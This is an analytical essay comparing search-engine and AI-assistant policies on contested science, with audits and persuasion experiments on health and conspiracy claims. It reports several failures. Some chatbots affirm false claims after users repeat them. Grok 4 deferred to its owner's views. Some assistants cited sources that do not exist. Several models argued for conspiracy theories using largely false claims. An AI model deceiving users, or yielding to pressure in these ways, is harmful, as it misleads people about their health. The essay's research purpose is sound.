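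| | Gemini | ChatGPT (October 2025 rules) | Claude | Grok (February 2026 copy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical claims | Nothing harmful that conflicts with medical consensus | Information, but no definitive advice | Frank information, as from a friend with a doctor's knowledge | No specific rule |
| Scientific questions | Facts supported by authoritative sources | Emphasis on the positions with the strongest scientific support | Confidence that matches the evidence, even against official bodies | Independent analysis |
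| Disputed questions | Several views, unless the user asks for one | Attention in proportion to acceptance and evidence | Balanced perspectives where relevant | Several perspectives on questions of value |
| Referral to professionals | A notice not to rely on answers as medical advice | A short disclaimer, advice to see a professional, or both | Referral when it is useful | No specific rule |

Google stays closest to the search rules of the 2010s because it judges medical claims against the consensus. OpenAI asks ChatGPT to look at scientific support, which usually leads to the same answer. Anthropic goes further and wants Claude's confidence to follow the evidence even when that is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies", and wants Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason.

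This is a significant break with search. Google's ranking relied on signs of authority because its software couldn't judge accuracy, whereas Anthropic's rule makes sense only if a model can weigh evidence reasonably well. In that case, the rule protects users when an agency gets something wrong, as the CDC did with its rewritten page on autism. Otherwise, users may get the model's mistakes instead of correct answers from people who know better.

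xAI has moved furthest from official sources. Its instructions of May 2025 warned Grok not to defer automatically to mainstream authority or media, and in July it told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, as Fortune (2025) reported. According to the copies on elifuzz, Grok also had to search for sources representing "all parties/stakeholders" when a controversial question required a search. That is sensible for a dispute about taxes. For vaccines and autism, it would bring in campaigners alongside paediatricians, much like Bing's double answers but without Bing's filter for reputable sources. The same prompt did require politically incorrect claims to be well substantiated, which offered some protection.

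Neither line is in the February 2026 copy, which calls for "independent analysis". xAI had introduced that phrase in July 2025 to fix Grok 4's deference to the company and its owner, Elon Musk. According to xAI's explanation, quoted in Willison (2025), Grok 4 sometimes searched for what xAI or Musk had said on a subject when people asked what it thought. That is harder to justify than a search engine's reliance on the CDC, which has expertise in medicine.

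### Balance and referral

Bing's double answers gave each side the same space, whatever the evidence. OpenAI's rule on proportion avoids this problem. OpenAI also tells ChatGPT not to resort to "false neutrality" where there is no valid opposing view, though it doesn't want ChatGPT to condemn people or try to persuade them. Anthropic similarly objects to answers kept deliberately vague to avoid controversy, which Askell and colleagues call "epistemic cowardice".

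Google's *Our approach to the Gemini app* uses examples to separate settled questions from open ones. Gemini should give a range of views on whether North Dakota is better than South Dakota, and a correction when asked for arguments that the moon landing was fake. Both examples are easy to classify. The quality raters of 2019 had in effect the same instruction, but they had difficulty working out whether a consensus existed. A model asked about climate engineering has to work that out before it can choose the right kind of answer.

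The companies disagree more about when to send people to a doctor. One of OpenAI's sample questions comes from someone who gets dizzy when standing up. The acceptable answer names a common cause, a sudden drop in blood pressure, lists triggers such as dehydration, and recommends seeing a doctor if the dizziness is frequent. An answer that only diagnoses the condition counts as a violation. The acceptable approach is similar to the one Google took in its 2016 symptom search, where it listed possible conditions but said it was not giving medical advice.

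OpenAI's *Usage policies* also forbid using its products to provide tailored medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". People can still ask medical questions. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, by the law firm Baker Donelson, describes the policy change essentially as an attempt to limit OpenAI's liability.

Askell and colleagues reject "overly cautious advice driven by fear of liability". They worry that a model trained always to recommend professional help on emotional topics, even when that isn't in the person's interest, could learn to care more about covering itself than about helping. Their argument is persuasive for a mild headache, but an automatic referral would have improved the first aid answers that Birkun and Gautam collected from Google, few of which told people to call an ambulance. Anthropic's approach therefore depends on Claude recognising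 an emergency from a short description.

### Google's raters and Google's wording

The clearest case of a search practice carried over to AI is on Google's results page, where the company's guidelines for quality raters now cover AI Overviews as well as ordinary results. In September 2025, Google added more AI Overview examples to the guidelines. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions* (2025) said that they "seem to mirror" the examples for featured snippets and knowledge panels. The update added one page to a 181-page document, so Google evidently thought most of its existing standards were still adequate.

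Google had already explained why it restricts search features more than ordinary results. According to its *Maximize access to information*, people may interpret the features as having "greater quality or credibility." The same reasoning applies at least as strongly to an AI Overview, which appears above the results and reads like a finished answer.

Gemini is a separate product from the results page, and the main evidence linking its rules to those for search is their similar wording. For search features, Google bars content that runs contrary to "scientific or medical consensus and evidence-based best practices". For Gemini, it bars medical claims at odds with "established scientific or medical consensus or evidence-based medical practices". The search rule is older. Search Engine Roundtable's *All Of Google Search Content Policies In One Place* (2021) shows that Google had a medical policy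 for search features by June 2021, when it had no public chatbot. Google also acknowledges that Gemini's guidelines draw on expertise and processes from its other products, although it doesn't name Search.

The Gemini rule covers only inaccuracies that could cause significant harm to someone's health, safety or finances, while the search rule as worded has no such condition. A false but harmless claim about how vitamins work might therefore break the search rule but not the Gemini rule.

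Google's rules for Gemini treat climate change differently from medicine, as YouTube did when it removed some medical falsehoods but only withdrew advertising from climate denial. Google's *Unreliable and harmful claims*, a policy for sites that carry its advertising, covers both anti-vaccine advocacy and content that contradicts "authoritative scientific consensus on climate change". Gemini's list of harmful inaccuracies includes medical information, false disaster alerts and inaccurate news about violence, but not climate denial. Gemini should still correct a user who calls global warming a hoax, since Google wants factual questions answered from authoritative sources, but the rule on harmful inaccuracies doesn't clearly apply.

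Google also depends on "a global network of raters" to help train and test Gemini. It doesn't say they are the same people who rate search results. Their role seems closer to that of YouTube's evaluators, whose decisions also trained software. If Gemini's raters share a mistaken belief about a medical question, the model could learn it directly, whereas in Search the mistake would first have had to get through a test of a ranking change.

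### Rules that only look alike

OpenAI lists scientific objectivity and public deliberation among the influences on its approach to neutrality, but not web search. Its aim of "fairly representing significant viewpoints from reliable sources" is much closer to Wikipedia's neutrality policy, which is to represent significant views fairly and in proportion. Search may still have had an indirect influence, because many of the pages and habits that shaped Google's results also shaped the text that companies use to train their models. This is a guess that no published rule confirms.

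Medical disclaimers are also poor evidence that AI assistants took their rules from search. Google tells people who search for health topics that its information "isn't medical advice" and that they should contact a healthcare provider if they are concerned. Google's *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* tells users not to rely on Gemini for medical, legal or financial advice. The two notices have the same purpose, but so do the disclaimers on health websites generally, so a company could have written either notice without having seen the other.

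| Search practice of the 2010s | Where it reappears | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Raters score results by written guidelines | AI Overviews | Shared system |
| Answers must not contradict medical consensus | Gemini | Shared wording |
| Human ratings train the software | Gemini | Resemblance (YouTube did this) |
| Medical falsehoods get a stricter rule than climate denial | Gemini | Resemblance |
| Open questions get more than one view | Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude | Resemblance (Bing did this) |
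| Health answers come with a disclaimer | Gemini, ChatGPT | Resemblance |

Some search practices have no counterpart in the rules for AI assistants because AI companies rejected them. Pinterest showed no results for certain vaccine searches, and Google withheld autocomplete predictions about a laboratory leak. OpenAI regards refusing to discuss a polarising subject as "itself a form of agenda", and doesn't want ChatGPT to avoid a topic just because it is controversial. If ChatGPT had existed in 2021, that rule would have required it to discuss the lab-leak theory and explain how likely scientists thought the theory was.

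### "Do vaccines cause autism?" in 2012, 2019 and 2026

A single example question makes the difference between these approaches easier to see. From Google's features and ranking methods in 2012 and 2019, we can infer roughly what each results page would have looked like, but not the exact order of the links.

In 2012, someone who typed "Do vaccines cause autism?" into Google would have seen mainly a list of results. Featured snippets, doctor-checked panels and fact-check labels didn't exist yet. Google's symptom lists, introduced that February, wouldn't have helped because the question isn't about a symptom. Google's ranking relied heavily on links between pages, which could favour a popular campaigner as much as a health agency. Readers had to choose a result, open it and decide whether to believe it. Most participants in Allam's experiment were poor at judging what to believe.

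By the end of 2019, Google's raters had to give the Lowest rating to a page claiming that vaccines cause autism. As Marie Haynes pointed out, Google classed such a page as one that could "potentially misinform users". After the ranking changes of the previous two years, a page from the CDC or a similar body probably appeared near the top of the search results. Google might also have copied a passage from that page into a featured snippet, or labelled a fact-checker's article with its verdict. A determined reader could still find campaigners' pages further down.

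In 2026, a person who asks an AI assistant whether vaccines cause autism gets one written answer. Under Google's rule, Gemini should answer no, because a yes would contradict medical consensus and might lead a parent to refuse a vaccine. ChatGPT should also give a clear no, because that position has the strongest scientific support. Claude should reach the same answer from the studies, and under Anthropic's rule on official bodies, the CDC's new page shouldn't change that answer. Grok should reach it by independent analysis, but xAI's instructions don't include a standard, such as medical consensus, that an outsider could use to check the result.

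A parent may instead ask *how* vaccines cause autism. In search, a leading question like this favoured pages that accepted the premise. Google's example about the moon landing suggests that Gemini should warmly explain why the claim is false and give the facts, then mention that some people believe it and list some of their popular arguments. It isn't clear whether Google would want the last part for vaccines, where the arguments could do more harm than those about the moon landing. OpenAI revised its rules on 18 August 2026 to clarify how assistants should handle "false or unsupported premises", according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

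The parent can also argue with the assistant about its answer, which no one could do with a results page. Under its February 2026 instructions, Grok should push back when it is confident of its facts, while admitting that it might be wrong. Political subjects are an exception. Vaccination is both a medical and a political question in the United States, so whether Grok should stand by its answer depends on whether it treats the subject as medical or political.

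### What assistants left out, and what they added

Assistants summarise sources instead of giving users a ranked list of competing ones. On a results page, the reader could see that the CDC and a campaigner disagreed and that Google had put one above the other. Gemini and ChatGPT can cite sources, and the rules for both encourage this in some cases, but an assistant chooses the sources and usually leaves out those it rejected. This spares the reader a lot of bad pages, but it also removes a chance to notice that the company has made a choice.

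AI assistants have also mostly dropped verdicts from named outside organisations. A fact-check label in Google Search came from a particular organisation, and YouTube's panels carried text from bodies such as the WHO or Britannica. An assistant may quote the same bodies, but it writes the conclusion itself, so a reader who distrusts the answer has no separate publisher to complain to. However, Google's experience with "Reviewed claims" shows that it is hard to attach an outside verdict to the right claim.

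Giving a single answer instead of a list of links also increases the influence of the model's own tendencies. Askell and colleagues note that Claude talks to so many people at once that nudging them towards its views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. They therefore want it to help people reason for themselves and to avoid a "homogenization of views". Google's first result raised a similar problem, but the other nine links on the page at least came from other publishers.

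Assistants also fit their replies to the user. Google calls Gemini "increasingly personalized", and OpenAI lets users adjust ChatGPT's default objectivity, as can businesses that build services on its models. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. OpenAI restricts such customisation in ChatGPT itself, where people expect objectivity. But a health company using the model outside ChatGPT might slant its answers on an open question, such as whether a food supplement is worth taking, without breaking an obvious rule.

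A search engine could find an essay against building tall blocks of flats only if somebody had published one, whereas OpenAI's rules generally allow ChatGPT to write one on request. Anthropic treats a persuasive essay as a performance, so Claude isn't lying if it writes one that doesn't reflect its own view, though it may add a caveat. Both companies also have rules against harm, which would presumably matter if somebody asked for a leaflet against measles vaccination.

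Gemini's rules on documents raise a similar problem. When a user uploads an article about climate change and asks for a summary, Google wants Gemini to summarize it without adding information or value judgments. The sample file is called "Combating-Climate-Change", so it is presumably consistent with the science. If the article said the planet wasn't warming, Gemini would, under a literal reading of the rule, summarize it faithfully without correcting it. YouTube's software would have put its climate panel under a video with the same message. The panel had serious weaknesses, but it at least showed viewers a relevant fact they hadn't asked for.

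Data voids remain a problem for assistants in a different form. Google warns that Gemini may answer badly when someone asks how many rocks to eat a day, because serious answers "rarely if ever appear in public training data". In 2018, Google's fix for snippets was to show no answer for some rare queries, but it wants Gemini to learn to answer more questions, "no matter how uncommon or unusual". Anthropic's rule that Claude should acknowledge a lack of knowledge is a better substitute for showing no answer.

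The rules for AI assistants are harder to check from outside than those for search. Allgaier could search for "geoengineering" and record the first 20 videos, and another researcher could repeat the search. Google describes language models as always producing "new and different responses", so a single answer is weak evidence of what other users receive. Auditors of an assistant have to ask each question many times, preferably in different words and with different user histories.

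### What the US government requires

In the 2010s, American politicians pressured search companies through letters and hearings. The federal government now also applies pressure through its purchasing. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, which the Federal Register published as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

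The first principle requires models to prioritise "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity" and to acknowledge uncertainty "where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory", as quoted in Akin Gump's *President Trump Signs Executive Orders on AI*. The second requires them to be neutral, nonpartisan tools. Developers must not intentionally build in political or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*.

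In a memo of 11 December, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies how to apply the principles. Government Executive (2025) and GovCIO Media reported that agencies had to put the requirements into new contracts, modify existing ones where possible and update their internal rules by 11 March 2026. In May 2026, the Energy Department passed the guidance on to its buyers in *Unbiased AI Principles* (2026).

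The truth-seeking principle doesn't mention scientific consensus or name any authority, which makes it closer to Anthropic's rule than to Google's. It leaves the hard task of deciding which information is reliable to whoever applies it. If a model is asked whether vaccines cause autism, a supplier could reasonably conclude that the studies agree and that the model should answer no. An official could quote the same sentence of the order, point to the CDC's page, and argue that reliable information is now contradictory, so the model must express doubt.

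The administration's other policies don't clarify the intended reading. Its AI Action Plan recommended that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) remove references to misinformation and climate change from its voluntary guide to managing AI risks, according to Route Fifty's *Trump’s order to remove ‘woke’ AI from government may have ‘downstream impacts’* (2025). Removing them doesn't require any model to deny that humans are warming the planet, but a company hoping for a federal contract might treat the removal as a signal and train its model to hedge.

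The order covers what agencies buy, so it doesn't directly govern the answers ChatGPT or Gemini gives the public. It could still affect those answers if a company finds it cheaper to train one model for both agencies and the public. The government's own assistant, America.gov, is a more immediate problem because its official sources on vaccines include the CDC's rewritten page. If an assistant isn't allowed to consult anything but official sources, it can't check whether reliable information contradicts them.

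## Do assistants handle contested science better than the search page did?

Assistants mostly handle old, famous false claims better than the search page did. Google's AI-written answers about chemtrails now usually give the scientific position straight away, whereas a search in the 2010s could return a page of conspiracy videos. Assistants do worse with newer theories, and some give in when a user keeps repeating a false claim. In a large trial of medical self-diagnosis, the researchers concluded that people would have been better off searching the web or trusting their own judgement than using an assistant.

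Most of the tests used models that have since been replaced, and none used the strongest public models of December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4. A poor accuracy score from early 2025 is therefore weak evidence of how accurate assistants are today. The experiments on people's beliefs should stay relevant longer, because their results depend on the readers as well as the models.

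### AI Overviews on chemtrails and 15-minute cities

In *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*, Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam describe a test much like Allgaier's. For a week in January 2026, they collected the first page of Google's results, including the AI Overviews, for queries about chemtrails and "15-minute cities". A 15-minute city is planned so that people live close to most of what they need, but conspiracy theorists believe the idea is a plot by global elites to monitor and control residents. Some queries were neutral, while others used a believer's vocabulary, such as "15 minute city segregation".

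The wording of a search noticeably changed the Overviews, but even conspiratorial searches usually got an answer that rejected the theory. The Overviews on chemtrails rarely mentioned the conspiracy theory, whereas Allgaier's YouTube search for "chemtrails" had returned almost only videos about it.

One in eight Overviews on 15-minute cities presented the false claims as one side of a legitimate debate. For example, the Overview for "15 minute cities versus smart cities control" described control as the focus of critics, "blurring the lines between convenience and surveillance". A reader could easily conclude that surveillance was part of the plan.

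That figure doesn't show how often ordinary users see such answers, because the researchers wrote many of the queries as a believer would. Some opposition to 15-minute cities is reasonable. Whether a city should restrict traffic is a political question, and an answer that reports the objections may be appropriate. As with "geoengineering", the same term covers both an open question and a conspiracy theory, and the software has to separate them in a few sentences.

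The ordinary links for the conspiratorial searches included YouTube videos and Facebook posts that promoted the theories, so a reader who skipped the Overview could have ended up with something worse.

A Google spokesperson replied that the vast majority of Overviews are accurate and that, like ordinary search, they look for web content that fits "the words in your query". The second point also describes the narrow search effect, since someone who types a slanted query may still get slanted material, which the Overview then presents as an answer.

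Kasianenko and colleagues take the chemtrails results as proof that Google can build effective guardrails and should extend them to newer theories. But the difference between the two searches may be partly due to what is on the web. Scientists and journalists have been debunking chemtrails for years, while few reliable pages discuss "15 minute city segregation", so the second search may lead into a data void.

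### Errors in health answers

In January 2026, Google removed AI Overviews from certain medical searches after the Guardian reported misleading answers, according to Storyboard18's *Google pulls AI Overviews from select medical searches after Guardian investigation* (2026). One of the questionable answers was about the normal range for liver blood tests. Google said it doesn't comment on individual removals and focuses on broad improvements.

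Google made much the same fix to featured snippets in 2018, also after public criticism. Users can't easily tell when Google has withheld an Overview, because the page looks the same when the software had nothing to offer. Missing autocomplete predictions had the same problem. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) describes markedly lower rates of Overviews on some searches as a sign of "undisclosed editorial discretion".

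Google may also find it harder to disclaim responsibility for text that its own software generates. Kasianenko and colleagues report that a Munich court recently found the company liable for false claims in AI Overviews. Google had argued that it warns users about errors and that they can check the answers themselves.

The broadest audit of chatbots on disputed health subjects tested them in February 2025, so it is already old. Researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek 50 questions each about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic* summarises the results, published in April 2026. The researchers called an answer problematic if it could plausibly lead a layperson towards ineffective treatment or harm. They judged 30% of answers somewhat problematic and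 another 20% highly problematic.

The questions were designed to push the chatbots towards misinformation, so half is probably well above the error rate that most users saw. The form of the question mattered a lot. About 50 answers were highly problematic, and 40 of these were replies to open-ended questions, which typically asked for a list. Asking for a list of alternative treatments encourages a model to name some, whether or not they work.

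The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer and worst on stem cells, athletic performance and nutrition. This resembles the difference between chemtrails and 15-minute cities. Models seem to handle a false claim well when many reliable people have already written about why it is false.

The chatbots compared badly with an ordinary list of links in two ways. None produced a fully accurate list of references, and some of the sources they cited didn't exist, whereas a search result at least leads to a real page. Their answers were also hard to read, at about the level of a college graduate, and Ludolph's experiment suggests that people would learn more from plainer wording.

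A more recent test covered four newer services, but on a subject that nobody disputes. *Artificial intelligence chatbots provide inadequately transparent and readable patient information*, published in November 2026, examined 44 answers about a wrist injury. Eight contained an inaccurate or misleading statement, four from Gemini 3.5 Flash and four from Microsoft's Copilot. The researchers found no such statements in the answers from ChatGPT 5.5 or Perplexity, and no potentially harmful advice in any answer. Eleven answers per service are too few to rank the four reliably.

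Climate has had less attention. It is hard to find a comparable accuracy audit of how assistants answer questions about global warming.

### The disappearing disclaimer

*A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) tested whether AI models' answers include a disclaimer that they are not medical advice, as Google's health panels did. The researchers asked every model 500 medical questions based on real searches, repeating each question three times. The table groups the models by the year the study assigned them.

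| Year | Models | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 26.3% |
| 2023 | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, Grok Beta | 12.4% |
| 2024 | Nine models, including Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.5% |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5, Grok 3, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.97% |

The decline is real but less steady than it looks. The 2022 figure comes from one model, and the 2024 average depends almost entirely on Gemini 1.5 Flash, which gave a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. The other models that year averaged a little over 1%, so most developers had already dropped the disclaimer by 2024, and Google did the same with its next model.

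The researchers also showed the models mammograms, chest X-rays and pictures of skin, and reported that disclaimers fell from 19.6% to 1.05%. The 1.05% figure is hard to reconcile with their other results. Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave a disclaimer for 68.8% of the X-rays and about a quarter of the other images, so the average for the four 2025 models is roughly 10%.

The researchers counted statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to advise, but not recommendations to see a doctor. A model that answered a question about chest pain with only "call an ambulance now" would have scored zero, although that may be the best advice it could give. The study therefore shows that models stopped describing their own limits, but not that they stopped sending people to a doctor.

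Sharma and colleagues want a disclaimer in every medical answer, adapted to how serious the question is. Adapting the disclaimer is a better idea than including one every time, because readers could easily start to ignore a fixed notice, as Science Feedback expected them to do with YouTube's panels. But the models included disclaimers in only 4.8% of answers about emergencies, compared with 12.6% of those about mental health, so the disclaimers weren't concentrated in the most urgent cases.

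The tests also used the models' developer interfaces, which may not behave like the apps people use. On Google's results page, for instance, the notice is separate from the answer. Gregory reports that it sits below the AI Overview in smaller, lighter type and is missing when users first see the medical advice. Google did not deny either point.

### Arguing with the answer

A user can spend an hour trying to change an assistant's answer. *AI chatbots can flip-flop on false claims when users keep repeating them* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a test of seven models in which researchers kept repeating the same false statement within a conversation. Depending on the model, between 0.08% and 12.3% of replies affirmed the statement, and some models switched unpredictably between accepting and rejecting it.

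Even the weakest model, at 12.3%, usually held its position. But a determined believer needs only one affirmative reply for a screenshot. Results also vary widely between models, so the claim that AI assistants resist pressure is true of some products and misleading about others.

A conversational style may also make users less wary, a problem that search pages of the 2010s didn't have, despite their many other faults. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes experiments at Penn State University in which people trusted a chatbot more when its style was more conversational, even if its information was "ridiculously wrong". They became more sceptical when they were given a website to check its answers.

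### Conversations with people who believe conspiracy theories

The best-known evidence in favour of assistants is *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their reasons for believing it. Software summarised each description in one sentence, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). Participants then discussed the theory with GPT-4 Turbo, which answered their particular reasons with evidence. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated.

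Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the effect was still there two months later. People who discussed one theory also became less confident in others. A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of a set of the model's claims as true, 0.8% as misleading and none as false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

In 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, issued an expression of concern, a formal warning to readers. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently, and a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. The corrected data, posted that September, cover 2,044 believers instead of 2,190, and the average reduction is still about 20%.

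Errors of this kind are embarrassing, but they don't undermine the finding, because other experiments have produced similar results. Brendan Nyhan, who published the most famous evidence that corrections backfire, told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result twice (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

Researchers have since tried the method on harder subjects. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, the Anti-Defamation League reports on a study it supported, in which conversations durably reduced these beliefs. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, tested 1,802 Republicans who believed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. A conversation reduced belief more than a simple statement that the claim was wrong, and the firmest believers changed most.

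The method also seems to work on theories that are just forming. Uko (2026), in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories*, describes tests with models from OpenAI and Google on theories about recent events, including the attempt on Donald Trump's life. Search engines did worst on new theories because reliable pages take time to appear.

The effect has limits. In the newest experiments, with GPT-5.2, only 23% of believers moved from the "true" half of the scale to the "false" half. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) also reports that people believed false claims less but showed no lasting improvement in telling true from false on their own.

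### Evidence, patience or neutrality?

Unlike a fact-check label, an assistant gives detailed evidence, never loses patience, and may seem impartial. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed such features one at a time in two experiments with 2,193 American believers.

| Version of the conversation | Model | Average fall in belief (points out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | GPT-4 | 10.9 |
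| AI told to inform, not persuade | GPT-4 | 11.6 |
| AI told to keep its replies short | GPT-4 | 13.8 |
| Participants warned that the AI would try to change their minds | GPT-4 | 9.1 |
| Presented to participants as a debate | GPT-4 | 11.9 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | GPT-4 | 3.8 |
| Standard | GPT-5.2 | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | GPT-5.2 | 11.8 |
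| Conversation about something else | GPT-5.2 | 1.4 |

Only the version without evidence did reliably worse than the standard one. In that version, the model still told people their theory was false, but then used stories and appeals to emotion. In 91% of its opening messages, it asked them to think about the people affected, such as the victims of the 11 September attacks. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

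Patience mattered little. A single message achieved an estimated 79% of the full effect, and short replies worked at least as well as long ones. When the researchers had another model rate each conversation, rapport and patience had no measurable link with how much people changed their views. Evidence and logical argument had the strongest link, followed by the use of sources and experts.

Most of the comparisons in these experiments could reliably detect only differences of at least about six or seven points, so they could have missed smaller effects. "Evidence" here also combines several things, including facts, reasoning and citations. Still, the drop without them is so large that it is hard to explain any other way.

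The finding supports another complaint from Kasianenko and colleagues, that AI Overviews often dismiss a conspiracy theory as "misinformation" without further explanation. That is close to the version without evidence. A short Overview has room for two or three specific facts, and the single-message result suggests that these could produce most of the effect.

The evidence on neutrality is more mixed. Warning people about the AI's aim made no reliable difference, and *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations worked equally well when people thought they were talking to a human.

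Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, got a different result with conspiracy theories about COVID-19. They had two groups talk to the same chatbot, but told one group it was an AI and the other that it was a person, such as a trainee journalist. Belief fell by 7 points in the group told it was an AI and by about 13 in the other, while it barely changed in a control group. Participants considered the supposed human more neutral, and those who saw their partner as neutral changed their minds more.

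There are two reasons to doubt that the label alone made this difference. The researchers excluded 87 people who suspected that the "human" was a machine, and such people may be harder to persuade in general. They had similar beliefs, ages and education to the people who stayed, but could have differed in ways the researchers couldn't check. Participants also rated neutrality after the conversation, and someone who had been persuaded might call their partner fair for that reason.

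A reputation for political bias does seem to make an assistant less persuasive. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers led some people to see a model as biased. Those people found it less persuasive and were less willing to repeat the exercise. Even false accusations of bias, like those against Google over autocomplete, could therefore weaken an assistant's corrections. Neutrality probably helps somewhat, though assistants still need evidence.

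### Vaccines and climate change

Ballot's COVID-19 result suggests that the headline figure of 20% may not apply to medicine. The theory participants chose most often in the original experiments was about President Kennedy's assassination, in which few people have much at stake. Ballot and colleagues argue that people's beliefs about their own health are harder to change. Their 7-point result fits that view, though it came from a different experiment with different people.

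Changing an intention may be harder still. One trial measured whether parents intended to vaccinate their child against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes several cancers, after a three-minute chatbot conversation, government health material, or neither. *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials* (2025) concludes that well-designed public health messages "may match or exceed" the effect of a short conversation.

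This is compatible with the experiments on evidence, because if the facts account for most of the persuasion, a good leaflet that contains them should also persuade people. Tailoring probably helps most when people hold unusual beliefs for unusual reasons, whereas many parents have the same few questions about a vaccine. A leaflet is also easier to check, because every parent gets the same text. The trial measured intentions, so it can't show whether any more children were vaccinated.

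Wang (2026), in *Countering climate misinformation with large language models*, had American adults use ChatGPT to evaluate climate claims. People who already accepted the scientific consensus found the claims and answers more credible, as did younger people and those familiar with ChatGPT. Sceptics, who had the most to learn, were the least inclined to believe them. YouTube's climate panel had the same problem, since viewers could dismiss it.

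Assistants may still be able to persuade climate sceptics. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) cite experiments in which conversations with AI reduced scepticism about both climate change and vaccines. But in such trials, researchers recruit people and have them discuss a belief, often with a model instructed to refute it. Outside a trial, sceptics decide for themselves whether to ask, how to phrase the question and when to stop.

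### A good model and a confused user

People usually search for health information because they feel ill and want to know what is wrong and whether to see a doctor, rather than to look into a disputed theory. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) tested how well 1,298 people in the United Kingdom could answer such questions with help. Participants read descriptions of medical problems, drawn from a set of ten, and had to identify the condition and decide what to do about it. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used another source of help.

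The models did well when the researchers tested them alone, but people using them did worse than the models had. The researchers said people were better off with an online search or their own judgement.

The researchers read 30 of the conversations to find out what had gone wrong. People often gave the models incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading or incorrect information back, according to Nature Asia (2026). A doctor would ask about a symptom the patient forgot to mention, and the pages a search engine finds may list several symptoms that the reader can recognise.

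All three models are now old, and stronger ones do very well on medical tests. CED Clinic's *General Purpose AI Models Beat Clinical AI Tools in Medical Study* describes a 2026 comparison in which GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 outscored specialised clinical tools on every measure. These scores don't show that newer models would do better with real users, since the older models had also done well when tested alone. A newer model would have to be better at asking questions, and only another trial with real users can show whether it is.

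This trial also shows a limit to what we can conclude from the conspiracy experiments, in which the user stated a belief clearly and the model only had to answer it. Someone with an odd pain in their side has no clear belief to state, and the quality of the answer depends on what they happen to mention.

### The same method, used for falsehoods

If evidence persuades people, false evidence might persuade them too. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a model then argued for or against it. All but one version of the instructions let the model lie. The table shows the average change in belief on the 100-point scale.

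| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it | False claims when arguing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |

Assistants were not consistently more persuasive when arguing against conspiracy theories than when promoting them. OpenAI's ordinary safeguards on GPT-4o did not reliably change how well it promoted them, and Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 followed the instruction to promote them in 88% to 97% of conversations.

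GPT-5.2 was the exception. When told to promote a theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused outright in another 15.6%. After these conversations, people were 14 points less convinced of the theory. A company can therefore build a capable model that resists this use, but most of the companies tested hadn't done so.

In the first experiment, which used GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, participants given misleading arguments for the conspiracy theory rated them as stronger and more informative than other participants rated the arguments against it. Their trust in AI also rose more. User satisfaction is therefore a poor guide to an assistant's accuracy.

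Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments cut the effect of its arguments for conspiracy theories by about two-thirds, without weakening its arguments against them. Part of the reduction came from cases where the model refused to argue for a theory or abandoned the argument as it set out the facts. When it did argue for one, it could still mislead by selecting true facts and omitting their context. Conspiracy videos often use this technique, and fact-checkers struggle with it because no single sentence is wrong.

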